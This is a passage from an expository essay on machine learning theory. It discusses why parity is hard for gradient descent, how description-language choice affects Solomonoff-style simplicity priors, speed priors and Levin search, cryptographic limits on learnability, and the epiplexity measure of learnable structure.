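Parity also becomes easier to learn if the training data include intermediate results. Suppose the subset has 25 positions. The first result could be the parity of the first two chosen bits, and each later result could add one more chosen bit, so every result is the parity of two earlier values. A learner that tried every possible pair at each of the 24 steps would test about 45,000 pairs, compared with 1.3 × 10^14 possible subsets in the original problem.

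*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) discusses a small case of this. The number of examples needed to learn a three-bit parity from statistical queries grows at least as the square of the string length. If one intermediate bit is given, the task becomes a two-bit parity, and the number grows roughly in proportion to the length. Chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, can help in the same way if training includes the intermediate steps.

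The target is now longer, with 24 results instead of one, but it is much easier to learn. However, whoever writes the intermediate results must already know the subset. If training rewards only the final label and the network has no other useful knowledge, the problem is as hard as before.

A language model may have such knowledge from other training. Vaintrob notes that a model trained on enough mathematics could recognise a parity problem and solve it by reasoning. This is consistent with the lower bounds, which apply to learning the subset through gradient updates on parity labels. The model would instead have learned a general method from a much richer set of examples.

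### A path of improvements

Vaintrob concludes that training can learn an algorithm only if it can build the algorithm from simpler pieces. Each piece must reduce the loss, and finding it must not require exponentially unlikely luck. Hänni compares this to the wheel, a simple idea that people can reach by thinking but that evolution, which like training proceeds by small changes, struggles to invent.

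This is their answer to the volume argument. Bushnaq agrees that it matters what training can find, but thinks local steps may lead further than they seem to. A learner might gradually acquire rules for choosing what to work on next, and eventually rules as powerful as formal logic.

Adding terms to a target can make it easier to learn. Suppose all inputs are +1 or −1 and the target is the product x₁x₂x₃x₄, a four-bit parity. No single input correlates with it, and neither does the product of any two or three inputs. If the target is instead x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, a network can learn the first term from a direct correlation and then add one input at a time. Abbe and others measure this difficulty with leap complexity, roughly the largest number of new inputs a learner must take in at once.

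A path to lower loss can also exist without being much use. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) studied tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs in stages by multiplication and can represent parity exactly. They proved that from any imperfect setting of the parameters there is a continuous path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises.

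But the loss landscape is extremely flat around the setting that gives every string even odds. Moving a small distance r away from it can lower the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1), where n is the number of inputs. With 64 inputs and a distance of 0.1, this limit is a constant times 10^-33. So a path helps gradient descent only if it is also steep enough to follow.

### Is parity typical?

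How much this matters for ordinary training depends on how many real tasks resemble parity. In their 2018 paper, Abbe and Sandon suggest that image and sound recognition usually don't. The objects in a photograph are related to whether it was taken outdoors, which is related to whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network probably already has some correlation with the colour of that pixel, and training can start by making small changes that strengthen it.

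Reasoning tasks may be more like parity. Abbe and colleagues think that networks could get stuck near their starting weights on arithmetic, graph problems and syllogisms, and they use parity as a simple model of such tasks. In physics, *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) argues that a distribution over strings with a parity constraint is hard for neural networks to learn. To extend the statistical query bound to networks, the paper assumes that all rearranged versions of the constraint are equally hard to learn from random starting weights.

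One commenter on Vaintrob's post says parity feels somewhat pathological but wouldn't be surprised to find similar problems in real training data. Vaintrob agrees that this is an important crux and is undecided. Most of the human thinking we understand in detail is highly parallel, but the brain may also run long sequences of steps that give no useful partial results. A language model that had to imitate these sequences would need an indirect way to learn them.

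The success of deep learning doesn't settle this, because networks succeed on the tasks where training found a path to a solution. If parity-like steps are common in those tasks too, Vaintrob expects networks to learn solutions that work but are less efficient than the best ones. The shortest program would then be a poor guide to which algorithm a network learns, even when the network gives the right answers.

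## The case that no description language is privileged

Parity has a short program in any ordinary programming language, so the dispute about search didn't depend on how we measure length. But a pattern's program length can vary greatly between languages, and no theorem shows which language is right. Several philosophers of science conclude that "short" is too indefinite to guide learning or explain it. If they are right, we can't ask whether learning difficulty follows program length until we specify a language.

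### What the constant hides

The invariance theorem states that for any two languages, the lengths of an object's shortest programs differ by at most a constant, which is the same for every object. Sterkenburg notes that if we instead start with a particular object and then choose the languages, the two lengths can differ by any amount.

Suppose s is a string of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary universal machine U, its shortest program almost certainly takes about a million bits. A second machine, V, starts by reading one bit. If the bit is 1, V prints s and halts; otherwise, it runs the rest of its input as a program for U. V is universal because it can run every program for U with one extra bit added at the front. But s has a one-bit program on V, so V's Solomonoff prior gives it a probability of at least one half. The invariance theorem still holds, but its constant is about a million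 bits because a program that makes U imitate V has to contain s.

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if we take any universal prior, add weight to one computable hypothesis, and scale everything else down, the result is still a universal prior. This holds even if that hypothesis starts with 99.9% of the weight.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald observed so far has been green, but it has also been "grue", a made-up word for things that are either green and already observed or blue and not yet observed. Goodman asked why we should expect the next emerald to be green rather than grue. In Neth's version, a sequence begins with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that switches to ones after the tenth zero. But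 if V's one-bit command prints ten zeros and then endless ones, V's mixture gives the eleventh bit a better than even chance of being a 1.

If the eleventh bit is another zero, the command's weight falls to zero, and V's mixture then makes the same forecasts as U's. In general, if another machine needs m extra bits to run U's programs, its mixture loses at most m bits more than U's on any data. To make the mixture wrong about each of the next million zeros, a language would have to lengthen ordinary programs by roughly a million bits. The invariance theorem therefore limits how much a strange language can worsen the forecasts.

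For small patterns, though, even a modest constant can be larger than the programs being compared. A yes-or-no rule on seven binary inputs can be written as a string of 128 bits, so its shortest program in an ordinary language is never much longer than 150 bits. If the compiler between two languages takes a few hundred bits, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the simpler of two such rules is the same in both languages.

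We could try to rule out rigged machines by requiring short compilers to and from some reference machine, but Leike and Hutter point out that we would still have to choose the reference machine. They also describe how Markus Müller tried to find natural machines by weighting each one by how easily others can simulate it. His attempt failed because no stable set of weights exists.

A bad description language can permanently harm a learner that also acts, because the learner's actions affect what evidence it sees, while a pure predictor sees the next bit whatever it forecasts. Leike and Hutter consider AIXI, an ideal agent that chooses its actions using a version of Solomonoff's prior. They choose a language that puts most of the prior weight on a world that gives no further reward if the agent ever departs from some fixed routine. As long as the routine gives reasonably high reward, the agent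 never departs from it and so never sees the evidence that would correct its belief.

### Any preference can count as simplicity

We can turn any prior into a preference for short descriptions. A hypothesis with probability P gets a codeword of log₂(1/P) bits, rounded up. Since the probabilities add up to at most 1, a self-delimiting code with these lengths always exists. Someone who gives a probability of 1/2 to a contrived cubic and 1/4 to a straight line can use a one-bit codeword for the cubic and a two-bit one for the line, so the cubic is simpler in this code.

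So saying that a learner prefers simple hypotheses is informative only if we also name the code. Sterkenburg makes a similar point about the claim that machine learning is getting closer to Solomonoff's predictor. For any computable prediction method, we can design a universal machine and a set of resource limits under which that method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor. The claim has content only if we choose the machine without looking at the method.

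We can even drop the rule that longer programs get less weight. In Solomonoff's construction, the machine reads fair coin tosses, so each extra bit of program halves the weight. Sterkenburg presents a theorem that a biased coin gives exactly the same class of predictors, provided that we can also vary the universal machine. If the coin lands on 1 nine times in ten, a program of 100 ones has a probability of about 1 in 38,000 and a program of ten zeros has a probability of 1 in ten billion, so the longer program gets far more weight.

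This supports Sterkenburg's view that the ideal predictor succeeds because it includes every computable hypothesis, not because it favours short ones. Sterkenburg thinks the theory offers someone designing a learner little advice beyond including as many hypotheses as possible.

This is right about eventual success, but the weights strongly affect how quickly a learner learns. If we swapped the weights of a 10-bit program and a 1,000-bit program, the mixture could lose up to 1,000 bits against the shorter program instead of 10, so it could need more data. The weights have to suit the patterns the learner will meet, and the proof of universality gives no reason to think that short programs in any particular language match those patterns.

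### Putnam's diagonal argument

Only an uncomputable predictor can include every computable pattern. Hilary Putnam showed this while criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that defeats it:

1. Make the first bit 0.
2. Run the predictor on the bits so far. If it gives a 1 a probability below one half, make the next bit a 1. Otherwise, make it a 0.
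3. Repeat step 2 forever. A program can do this, because the predictor is computable, so the sequence is computable too.
4. After the first bit, the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. It therefore never learns the sequence, and it loses at least 1 bit at every step.

After n bits, of which k were ones, a well-known rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being a 1. A sequence can be built to defeat this rule by making the next bit a 1 whenever that probability is below 1/2, and a 0 otherwise. The first bit is a 0. The probability is then 1/3, so the next bit is a 1. It rises to 2/4, so the next bit is a 0, and then falls to 2/5, so the next bit is a 1. The sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, and Laplace's rule never learns to predict this pattern.

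We could extend the rule to check for alternation, but another sequence would defeat the extended predictor. The argument does not work against Solomonoff's mixture because step 3 fails when no program can compute the predictor's forecasts, as is the case for the mixture.

The defeating sequence also has a fairly short program, which consists of the predictor's code and a few extra lines. So a predictor with a 10,000-bit program must fail on some pattern whose program is only slightly longer. The ideal predictor would lose little more than 10,000 bits in total on this pattern, while the computable one would keep losing bits forever. The same applies to a neural network and its training procedure if we treat them as a single forecasting program. However, the pattern is built to defeat one particular predictor, and the argument gives no reason to think that the predictor will ever meet it.

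### Neth's dilemma

Critics object that Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of description language and that nobody can compute it. Defenders reply that the priors for different universal machines almost surely converge on the same forecasts as data accumulate, and that we can approximate the prior, for instance by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that defenders can't rely on both replies at once.

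The convergence theorem requires that the two priors give probability zero to the same events. Solomonoff priors meet this condition. But by Putnam's argument, every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different sequences.

For example, suppose one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin toss, while a second gives half its weight to fair tosses and half to endless zeros. After 20 zeros, the second assigns a probability of about 99.9999% to the zeros never ending. The first assigns this a probability of 0, and no number of further zeros will change that. Seeing the same evidence has therefore increased their disagreement. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior allows something that another rules out, the prior that allows it must give some probability to the two ending up in maximal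 disagreement.

Accepting only approximations that rule out the same sequences would mean assuming in advance that certain computable patterns never occur, and a universal prior was appealing because it made no such assumption. A defender could also say that the uncomputable prior represents a learner's real beliefs and the approximation is only a tool for reporting them, but Neth doubts that a physical agent can have beliefs it couldn't possibly compute.

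The dilemma damages the claim of universality more than it damages practical methods. Neth shows that convergence isn't guaranteed, but doesn't show that the approximations people use diverge. If two approximations both give some weight to the true source of the data, both will come to predict the data well. Learning difficulty, however, depends on how much data convergence takes, and a guarantee of eventual convergence doesn't determine that.

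### Few hypotheses, not short ones

The finite-sample bound of Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues doesn't need an uncomputable predictor, and it appears to favor short rules directly. Shalizi (2010) argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* that the bound works only because there are few short rules. Any equally small set of rules would work as well if we chose it before seeing the data.

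In Shalizi's example, we number all possible rules and keep only those whose number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, this leaves 168 rules. The probability that any of them has an error rate above 1% and still fits every example is at most 168 × 0.99^1000, or about 0.7%. Yet the largest rule number has about 10^2990 digits, so that rule is extremely long when written out.

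The example isn't quite as strong as it looks, because "rule number m^(m^m), with m = 997" is itself a short description. But Shalizi adds that a random set of the same size would work too, and the members of a random set usually have no short programs. Someone who already has the list can still specify any of its 168 rules with eight bits. So a small set gets a good bound if it is chosen in advance, and any such set gives us a language in which its members have short descriptions.

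In a related argument, Daniel Herrmann's *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020) describes an "anti-Occam" learner that considers only a fixed number of the most complex hypotheses. This learner needs no more examples than one that considers the same number of the simplest hypotheses, provided that some hypothesis in its set fits the data.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that there is often no most complex hypothesis, because descriptions can be arbitrarily long. Their more important objection concerns Herrmann's proviso, since a small set is useless unless it contains the true rule or something close to it, and we would need remarkable prior knowledge to expect this of Shalizi's 168 rules. An Occam learner can instead start with the shortest descriptions and allow longer ones until something fits. The number of possible descriptions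 grows exponentially with length, so this keeps the set relatively small for as long as possible.

An Occam learner only has to run efficiently and find a rule whose length grows more slowly than the data. It doesn't have to find the shortest rule, which can be computationally infeasible. Suppose the true rule takes 100 bits and the learner may use up to 100 bits times the square root of the number of examples. With a million examples, it may return a rule of 100,000 bits, and the finite-sample bound limits the rule's error rate to about 7%. With 100 million examples, the rule may take a million bits, but the limit falls to about 0.7%.

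Keinath-Esmail and Louis say that language dependence is "not a bug", because the choice of language affects what a learner can learn. Their example concerns rules that join a few AND-conditions with OR, such as "(a and b) or (c and d)". With three AND-conditions, finding a rule of this form that fits the data is as hard as colouring a graph with three colours, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for that. But we can rewrite every such rule as an AND of OR-conditions. The one above becomes "(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)". A learner can easily find a rule in this form by starting with every possible OR-condition on up to three inputs or their opposites, and deleting each one that a positive example violates.

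The easier form can be much longer. If each of the three AND-conditions has ten different inputs, the original rule contains 30 inputs. The rewritten rule has 1,000 OR-conditions and contains 3,000 inputs, counting repeats. So a longer description of the same function can take far less searching to find.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that none of this makes simple hypotheses more likely to be true. They quote Judea Pearl's remark from 1978 that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". They argue on practical grounds that when we know little about a problem, it makes sense to start with short descriptions and work upwards. But this advice works in any language that has a shortest description, so it is no reason to prefer one language to another.

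### A network's own language

The method that turns a prior into a code also works for neural networks, with each function's share of parameter-space volume as its prior probability. The length of a function's codeword is then the negative logarithm of its volume share, rounded up. So this negative logarithm is already a description length, in a language that the architecture and the starting distribution define.

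Sceptics are therefore not surprised that parameter-space cost and program length disagree. They think the difference between the two description languages explains the disagreement, without a theory of deep learning. In the million-switch lock example, the single neuron's language has no command for repetition, so its description of an alternating code is no shorter than its description of a random one. Python has loops, so its description of the alternating code is far shorter.

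Sterkenburg applies similar reasoning to experiments in which randomly drawn networks favoured functions that a standard compression algorithm can shorten. The finding may be important, but Sterkenburg sees little use in treating this bias as a stand-in for Solomonoff's universal prior. The bias is a particular one, and researchers still have to work out which kinds of data it suits.

However, the invariance theorem applies only to universal languages, and a single neuron is far from universal, so it can't be treated as just "one more language". For the lock, the gap between program length and parameter-space cost therefore grows with the number of switches instead of staying below a constant. Bushnaq's second conjecture, if true for some architecture, would rule out such growing gaps for that architecture.

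The other difference is search. With the known network for k-bit parity, the function's description length in parameter space grows only slightly faster than k². Parity therefore has a reasonably short description in a network's own language too. Yet Shoshani and Shamir proved that, in their setting, gradient descent needs exponentially many steps to learn it, so changing the language can't explain that failure.

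### Accessibility instead of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that any preference can be described as a preference for simplicity. They keep the program-length prior but measure length relative to what the learner already has.

Their example of a rule on the numbers from 0 to 18, which leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, also shows why counting hypotheses isn't enough. If we again keep only remainders after division by 19, there are 19² = 361 straight lines of the form a₁x + a₀, and only the line x fits. There are 19⁴ = 130,321 formulas of the form a₃x³ + a₂x² + a₁x + a₀. Nineteen of these fit, and each gives a different value at 0, so this larger class makes no prediction there.

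So far this favours the smaller class. But there are also 361 formulas of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, and only one of them, the contrived cubic, fits. Judged only by the number of hypotheses, this class is as good as the straight lines.

Ebtekar and colleagues distinguish the straight line from the cubic by asking what a learner could have written down before seeing the examples. It's easy to write a predictor that predicts x after seeing only that 4 goes to 4, whereas the cubic has all three examples built in. They therefore call the straight line, but not the cubic, accessible.

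To make this precise, they let every program read a second tape that holds the learner's background information. The new mixture still weights programs by length. Suppose a rival predictor has code p, and let I be the number of bits of log loss that the mixture would save on the data if it could also read p. The regret theorem takes three steps:

1. If the mixture can read p, it includes a short program that runs p. Its loss then exceeds the rival's by at most a constant.
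2. Taking p away raises the mixture's loss by I bits, by the definition of I.
3. So without p, the mixture's loss exceeds the rival's by at most I bits plus the constant.

For instance, suppose the rival's code has a million bits. Most of them are random numbers unrelated to the data, but 300 bits encode some of the answers. Solomonoff's original bound would allow a regret of about a million bits, while the new bound allows about 300, ignoring the constant.

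A companion theorem limits how the rival could have obtained those 300 bits. If someone writes a predictor using the same background information, random numbers and r bits of new code, the predictor contains on average at most r bits of extra information about the data, plus a constant. Someone who adds 50 bits of new code therefore can't expect to beat the mixture by much more than 50 bits.

This mostly supports the sceptics' view that no description language is privileged. Ebtekar and colleagues note that when the background information is finite, their method is ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different universal machine. Machine V, with its one-bit command for a million coin tosses, is a good choice for a learner that already has those tosses stored.

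But they give a reason for choosing one machine over another, which the invariance theorem doesn't. A learner should use the language that makes its knowledge easy to use, because nobody with the same knowledge can expect to do much better. This also explains why V seems like cheating. If someone builds V and the string then turns up, we suspect the builder already knew the string.

Some choice remains, because the constants in both theorems depend on the reference machine that reads the background information. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest a machine that people could agree on, with short interpreters for the languages they already share. This is sensible but still a convention. The new mixture is also uncomputable, so Neth's dilemma applies to its approximations too.

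The regret theorem also holds only for log loss. If we count wrong guesses instead, Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which the mixture guesses every bit wrong, while one of "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time. That sequence is uncomputable, and Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that anything like it would arise naturally.

They also suggest where a useful starting bias might come from. Imagine a huge population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule that turns each number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. Each day brings a new number, and only creatures whose rule returns it unchanged survive. If the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11, every creature still alive after the third day has a rule that returns all three unchanged. If the original population contained every rule equally often, only one in 19 of these survivors will get the fourth day right.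 But if creatures form from parts that act as simple circuits, rules with simple circuits will be more common from the start, and more creatures will survive the fourth day.

This would make some languages better than others in our world, as a matter of physics rather than mathematics. A sceptic can accept this claim about which bias suits the data we meet, but it doesn't follow that an artificial network has the same bias. Anyone who expects a network to learn whatever is short in Python still has to show that Python and the network's own language rank the relevant functions similarly.

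## Does counting computing time close the gap?

The Kolmogorov complexity (K) of a pattern doesn't count how long its shortest program takes to run, so K can be small for something that no learner could compute. We might repair the measure by counting a program's running time as well as its length. This would deal with patterns whose programs are short but slow. It wouldn't explain why gradient descent struggles to learn the parity of 50 bits, which a computer can work out in a few hundred steps. A program's running time doesn't include the time a learner needs to find the program, which can be enormous even when the program runs quickly.

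### Levin complexity and Levin search

Levin, who made Solomonoff's prior rigorous, also proposed a measure that counts time. The Levin complexity of a string x is

Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log₂ t(p, x) over all programs p that print x,

where |p| is the program's length in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. Each doubling of the running time costs one bit. A 100-bit program that runs for a million steps therefore costs about 120 bits, the same as a 110-bit program that runs for a thousand.

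The logarithm comes from Levin's universal search, a method of searching for programs that, as Schmidhuber describes it, works in phases. In phase i, the search runs every program of up to i bits and gives a program of ℓ bits 2^(i−ℓ) steps. If the programs are self-delimiting, phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total. A program of ℓ bits that needs t steps finishes in about phase ℓ + log₂ t. By then the whole search has used roughly 2 × 2^ℓ × t steps. The base-2 logarithm of this number is ℓ + log₂ t + 1, which is the program's Levin cost plus one.

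So for this one learner, a program's length and running time determine how long the search takes. If a 20-bit program solves the problem in a thousand steps, Levin search finds it within about two billion steps, or a few seconds on an ordinary computer. A 100-bit program that runs equally fast takes about 2.5 × 10^33 steps to find.

Levin search can also look for a program that solves the problem, instead of one that states the answer. Given parity examples, it would eventually find Gaussian elimination. If the shortest code for elimination takes 1,000 bits, the search is slower than elimination by a factor of about 2^1000. Theorists call Levin search optimal because this factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but a factor this large makes the method unusable in practice.

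### The speed prior

*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* turns the same phases into a prior called the speed prior. It postulates that the total probability of everything that takes longer than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t. Each phase of the search takes about twice as long as the one before, so the prior gives it half the probability.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a variant that is easier to compare with Solomonoff's. It gives a program p that prints x a weight of

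2^-|p| / t(p, x).

Up to a constant factor, the original speed prior behaves as if it weighted each program p by 2^(-2|p|) / t(p, x), so each extra bit of program length divides the weight by four instead of two.

Penalizing programs for running time hardly changes the amount of data the ideal learner needs. Suppose a 100-bit program takes n² steps to print the first n bits of a sequence. Its weight in the variant is 2^-100 / n², so the predictor's total loss is at most 100 + 2 log₂ n bits. After a million bits, that bound is about 140 bits, compared with 100 for Solomonoff's mixture. More generally, Filan and colleagues proved that the number of errors grows only logarithmically on any deterministic sequence computable in polynomial time.

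But no program can compute the variant's forecasts in polynomial time. Putnam's construction takes a predictor and builds a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step. If the variant ran in polynomial time, so would the program for the sequence built from it. The variant would then have to make only a logarithmic number of errors on that sequence, which contradicts its being wrong at every step.

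The original speed prior isn't computable in polynomial time in general either. It can be computed in polynomial time when a polynomial-time program generates the data, but even then the computing time includes a factor that grows exponentially with the program's length, because the search doesn't start an ℓ-bit program until phase ℓ.

### Limited machines and circuits

We can also impose a hard limit on time instead of a gradual penalty. Bushnaq considers a universal machine with a fixed amount of memory that stops after a fixed number of steps. The learner averages over every program of a given length on this machine. The true source of the data may be too slow to run there, so the bound refers to any program μ\* that does fit:

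learner's total log loss ≤ length of μ\* + total log loss of μ\*.

For example, if a 500-bit program fits within the limits and loses 0.01 bits more per label than the true source, the learner's extra loss over a million labels is at most 500 + 10,000 bits. A weaker form of the invariance theorem also holds under these limits. Switching to another universal machine adds a constant to the program's length, but it may also require more memory and a time limit proportional to t log t instead of t.

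The bound is useful only if a fast, accurate program exists. Bushnaq thinks that some problems probably have no such program, and doesn't know why so many real problems do. The ideal learner also has to run every program on its list. The time limit makes this computable by ensuring that every run ends, but 500-bit programs would require 2^500 runs, which is impractical.

Hänni would rather compare networks with circuits than with programs, because a short program that runs for a long time may have no small circuit. Circuit size penalizes running time far more heavily than Levin complexity (Kt) does. Running a loop a million times adds about 20 bits to Kt, but it can add millions of gates to a circuit. Hänni also finds it plausible, though with less confidence, that some version of a circuit prior is closer to how the physical world works.

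This is a good reason to prefer circuits when asking what a network can express, but it doesn't help with search. The parity of 50 bits needs only about 200 AND, OR and NOT gates.

### Short, fast and out of reach

The parity example may only show that gradient descent is a poor learner, since elimination solves the problem easily. Cryptography provides functions that no learner seems able to learn. A pseudorandom function takes an input and a secret key. Anyone who knows the key can compute the output quickly, but the outputs look random to anyone who doesn't.

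Suppose the key has 128 bits, the code for the function takes 5,000 bits, and each output is a single bit that takes 10,000 steps to compute. The whole program is then 5,128 bits long, and counting time adds only about 13 more. As with parity, very little data is enough to determine the key. After 148 examples, the chance that any wrong key still fits is only about one in a million.

A learner that knows the code but not the key can try the keys one by one, which takes up to 2^128 attempts. At a trillion keys per second, it would need about five billion billion years on average. For a well-designed function, nobody knows a much faster method.

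A weighted sum, by contrast, is easy for gradient descent to learn. With 600 inputs and ten arbitrary bits per weight, its program is longer than the previous function's, at over 6,000 bits, and Levin complexity ranks it as harder. No measure that only adds a small penalty for running time to program length can rank these two functions correctly by learning difficulty.

Goldberg and colleagues give the standard proof that no efficient learner can predict a secure pseudorandom function, even slightly better than chance:

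1. Suppose such a learner exists. Give it examples from an unknown source, which is either the pseudorandom function with a random key or a truly random function.
2. Ask it to predict the output for a new input. If the source is truly random, the learner is right half the time, because the examples reveal nothing about the new output.
3. If the source is the pseudorandom function, the learner is right noticeably more often. By repeating the test we can tell the two sources apart, which contradicts the assumption that the function is secure.

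The proof holds whatever form the learner's answer takes. Servedio credits Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant with the first results of this kind, for Boolean formulas and finite automata (simple machines with a fixed number of internal states). Earlier results typically showed that finding a rule of a prescribed form is hard, whereas Kearns and Valiant showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, predicting the labels is hard for any efficient method.

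*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a later result about a kind of neural network, which Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov obtained using public-key encryption. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An attacker can encrypt random messages to produce as many pairs of coded text and message as a learner needs. A learner that picked up the decryption rule from these examples could decrypt other people's messages. For one encryption scheme, a network with a single hidden layer of threshold units can compute the decryption rule. So if the scheme is secure, no efficient learner can learn all such networks, however it represents what it learns.

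Noise also makes parity hard for every known method. Suppose each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. Elimination works by adding equations together, so the errors build up. The sum of two labels is right 82% of the time, but the sum of 25 is right only about 50.2% of the time. An ideal learner needs only about twice as many examples as it would without noise, since each label still carries about half a bit of information. Cryptographers assume that no fast method exists, but nobody has proved it.

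### What is proved and what is assumed

The implications above are theorems, but they assume that one-way functions exist, which is a conjecture. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs, and they exist if and only if pseudorandom functions do. Proving P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough to show that either exists, because problems can be hard in the worst case and easy on typical inputs. Goldberg and colleagues' survey, from October 2026, still treats the existence of one-way functions as an open question.

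Russell Impagliazzo and Levin proved that the connection with learning holds in both directions. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states their theorem in terms of universal extrapolation. For an efficient program that turns random bits into an output, the extrapolator is given only the output and must produce random bits that could have led to it, with nearly the right probabilities. It could then predict a sequence by finding random bits that could have produced the first part and running the program on them to get the rest. Apart from technicalities about input lengths, such extrapolation is possible for every efficient program if and only if one-way functions don't exist.

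One direction is easy to see, because if the program is a one-way function, producing suitable random bits means reversing it. The other direction is harder to show, because the extrapolator has to sample fairly among the possible causes instead of finding just one.

*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) adds that universal extrapolation is infeasible exactly when it is at least mildly hard, on average, to compute the length of the shortest program that produces a given string within a time limit.

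Goldberg and colleagues also describe what would happen if such measurements were easy. Suppose an efficient test could tell strings with a short, fast program from strings with no comparably short program at any speed. A learner could then predict, in polynomial time, any sequence generated by a fast program, and the data it needed would grow roughly in proportion to the program's length. Counting computing time would close the gap, up to polynomial factors. But one-way functions couldn't exist, and most of modern cryptography would fail.

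Quantum computers probably wouldn't remove the barrier. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) proves that no efficient quantum algorithm can learn to predict every efficiently generated quantum source if a quantum relative of one-way functions exists.

These results rule out a learner that succeeds on every short, fast program. They are much weaker evidence about the patterns that people want networks to learn. As Zhao points out, the hard examples in Klivans and Sherstov's proof are encrypted random messages, which have little in common with photographs or ordinary text. Program length might still track difficulty fairly well on natural data, but if so, it must be because of the data and the learner, since a short program and a short running time aren't enough to make a pattern easy to learn.

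### When a longer hypothesis is easier to find

A learner can sometimes avoid a hard search by accepting a longer answer. One example is the earlier rule that joins three AND-conditions with OR. Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved that no efficient algorithm can learn these rules if its answer must have the same form, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. Deleting OR-conditions avoids this difficulty by producing a longer answer in a different form. The learner never has to guess which conditions are right, because this method never deletes a correct one.

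In exchange, the learner needs more data. With 100 inputs, describing a rule with three AND-conditions takes about 475 bits, since each input can appear as it is, appear negated or be absent from each condition. By the finite-sample bound, about 3,300 examples are enough for an error rate below 10% with 99% confidence. Zhao gives a convenient upper limit of 8d³ bits for the longer form with d inputs. That is 8 million bits here, and by the same bound about 55 million examples are enough.

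In return, the learner checks at most about 8 million conditions against each example. Trying the short rules one by one could require testing more than 10^142 of them. The target function has the same K in both cases.

Zhao sees a parallel with oversized neural networks. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that for a threshold network with three computing nodes, it is NP-hard to decide whether any setting of the weights fits a given set of examples. Practitioners usually train networks far larger than the task seems to need, which are often easier to fit. Under standard theory, these larger networks need more data because they can express more functions.

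The parallel is suggestive but incomplete. The deletion method has been proved to work, but there is no such general proof for training a large network. Allowing a longer hypothesis also doesn't always help. It makes no difference when the target is a secure pseudorandom function.

### What a limited learner can extract

All the measures so far ask how short a description of the data can be. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much of that description consists of patterns and how much is noise, as seen by a learner with limited computing time. They consider programs that assign probabilities to the possible data X and run within T steps. Among these, let P\* be the program that minimises

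|P| + the average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the number of bits needed to encode the data using that program. The *epiplexity* of the data is the length of P\*, and the *time-bounded entropy* is the number of bits needed to encode the data using P\*. A million coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity, because the best available program is a tiny one that gives every string equal probability. A string of alternating bits has very little of either.

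Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity differ from older measures on pseudorandom data. Suppose a generator stretches a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. Each output can be produced by a short, fast program, so its Levin complexity is low. Finzi and colleagues proved that if the generator is secure, the time-bounded entropy for polynomial-time programs is nearly a million bits and the epiplexity is close to a small constant. The data are practically indistinguishable from noise for such programs, which can extract hardly any pattern from them.

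Nobody can search all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler method measures the area between the loss curve and its final value. If the loss starts 2 bits per token above its final value and falls in a straight line over 100 million tokens, the area is 100 million bits. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once. A more rigorous method trains a second network on data generated by the first and adds up how much their predictions differ. The simpler method usually gives an estimate several times larger, but the two mostly agree on which datasets have more epiplexity.

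One experiment used cellular automata, in which each cell in a row repeatedly updates according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. A transformer saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates. Under rule 15, which shifts the row and flips every cell, the network quickly learned to predict perfectly. Under rule 30 it made no progress. Under rule 54 it kept improving throughout training, and the data had much higher epiplexity. Programs for the three rules are almost the same length and each performs 3,072 cell updates, so neither K nor Levin complexity predicts the difference.

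In another experiment, the team hid some of the starting cells, and the network had to work out the missing bits from the result of four updates under rule 30. Each hidden bit adds almost nothing to the length of the program that generates the data, but the computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, much as if the network had to learn to check every possibility.

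More computation can also change which program is best. Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final row under rule 54 directly with networks that wrote out the intermediate rows. With a small computing budget, the direct networks did better. They seemed to learn a growing collection of rules about moving patterns and their collisions, so their epiplexity rose. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks did better and the epiplexity fell sharply, probably because these networks had learned the short rule itself. A learner with limited computing time may therefore do better with a longer program than the one that generated the data.

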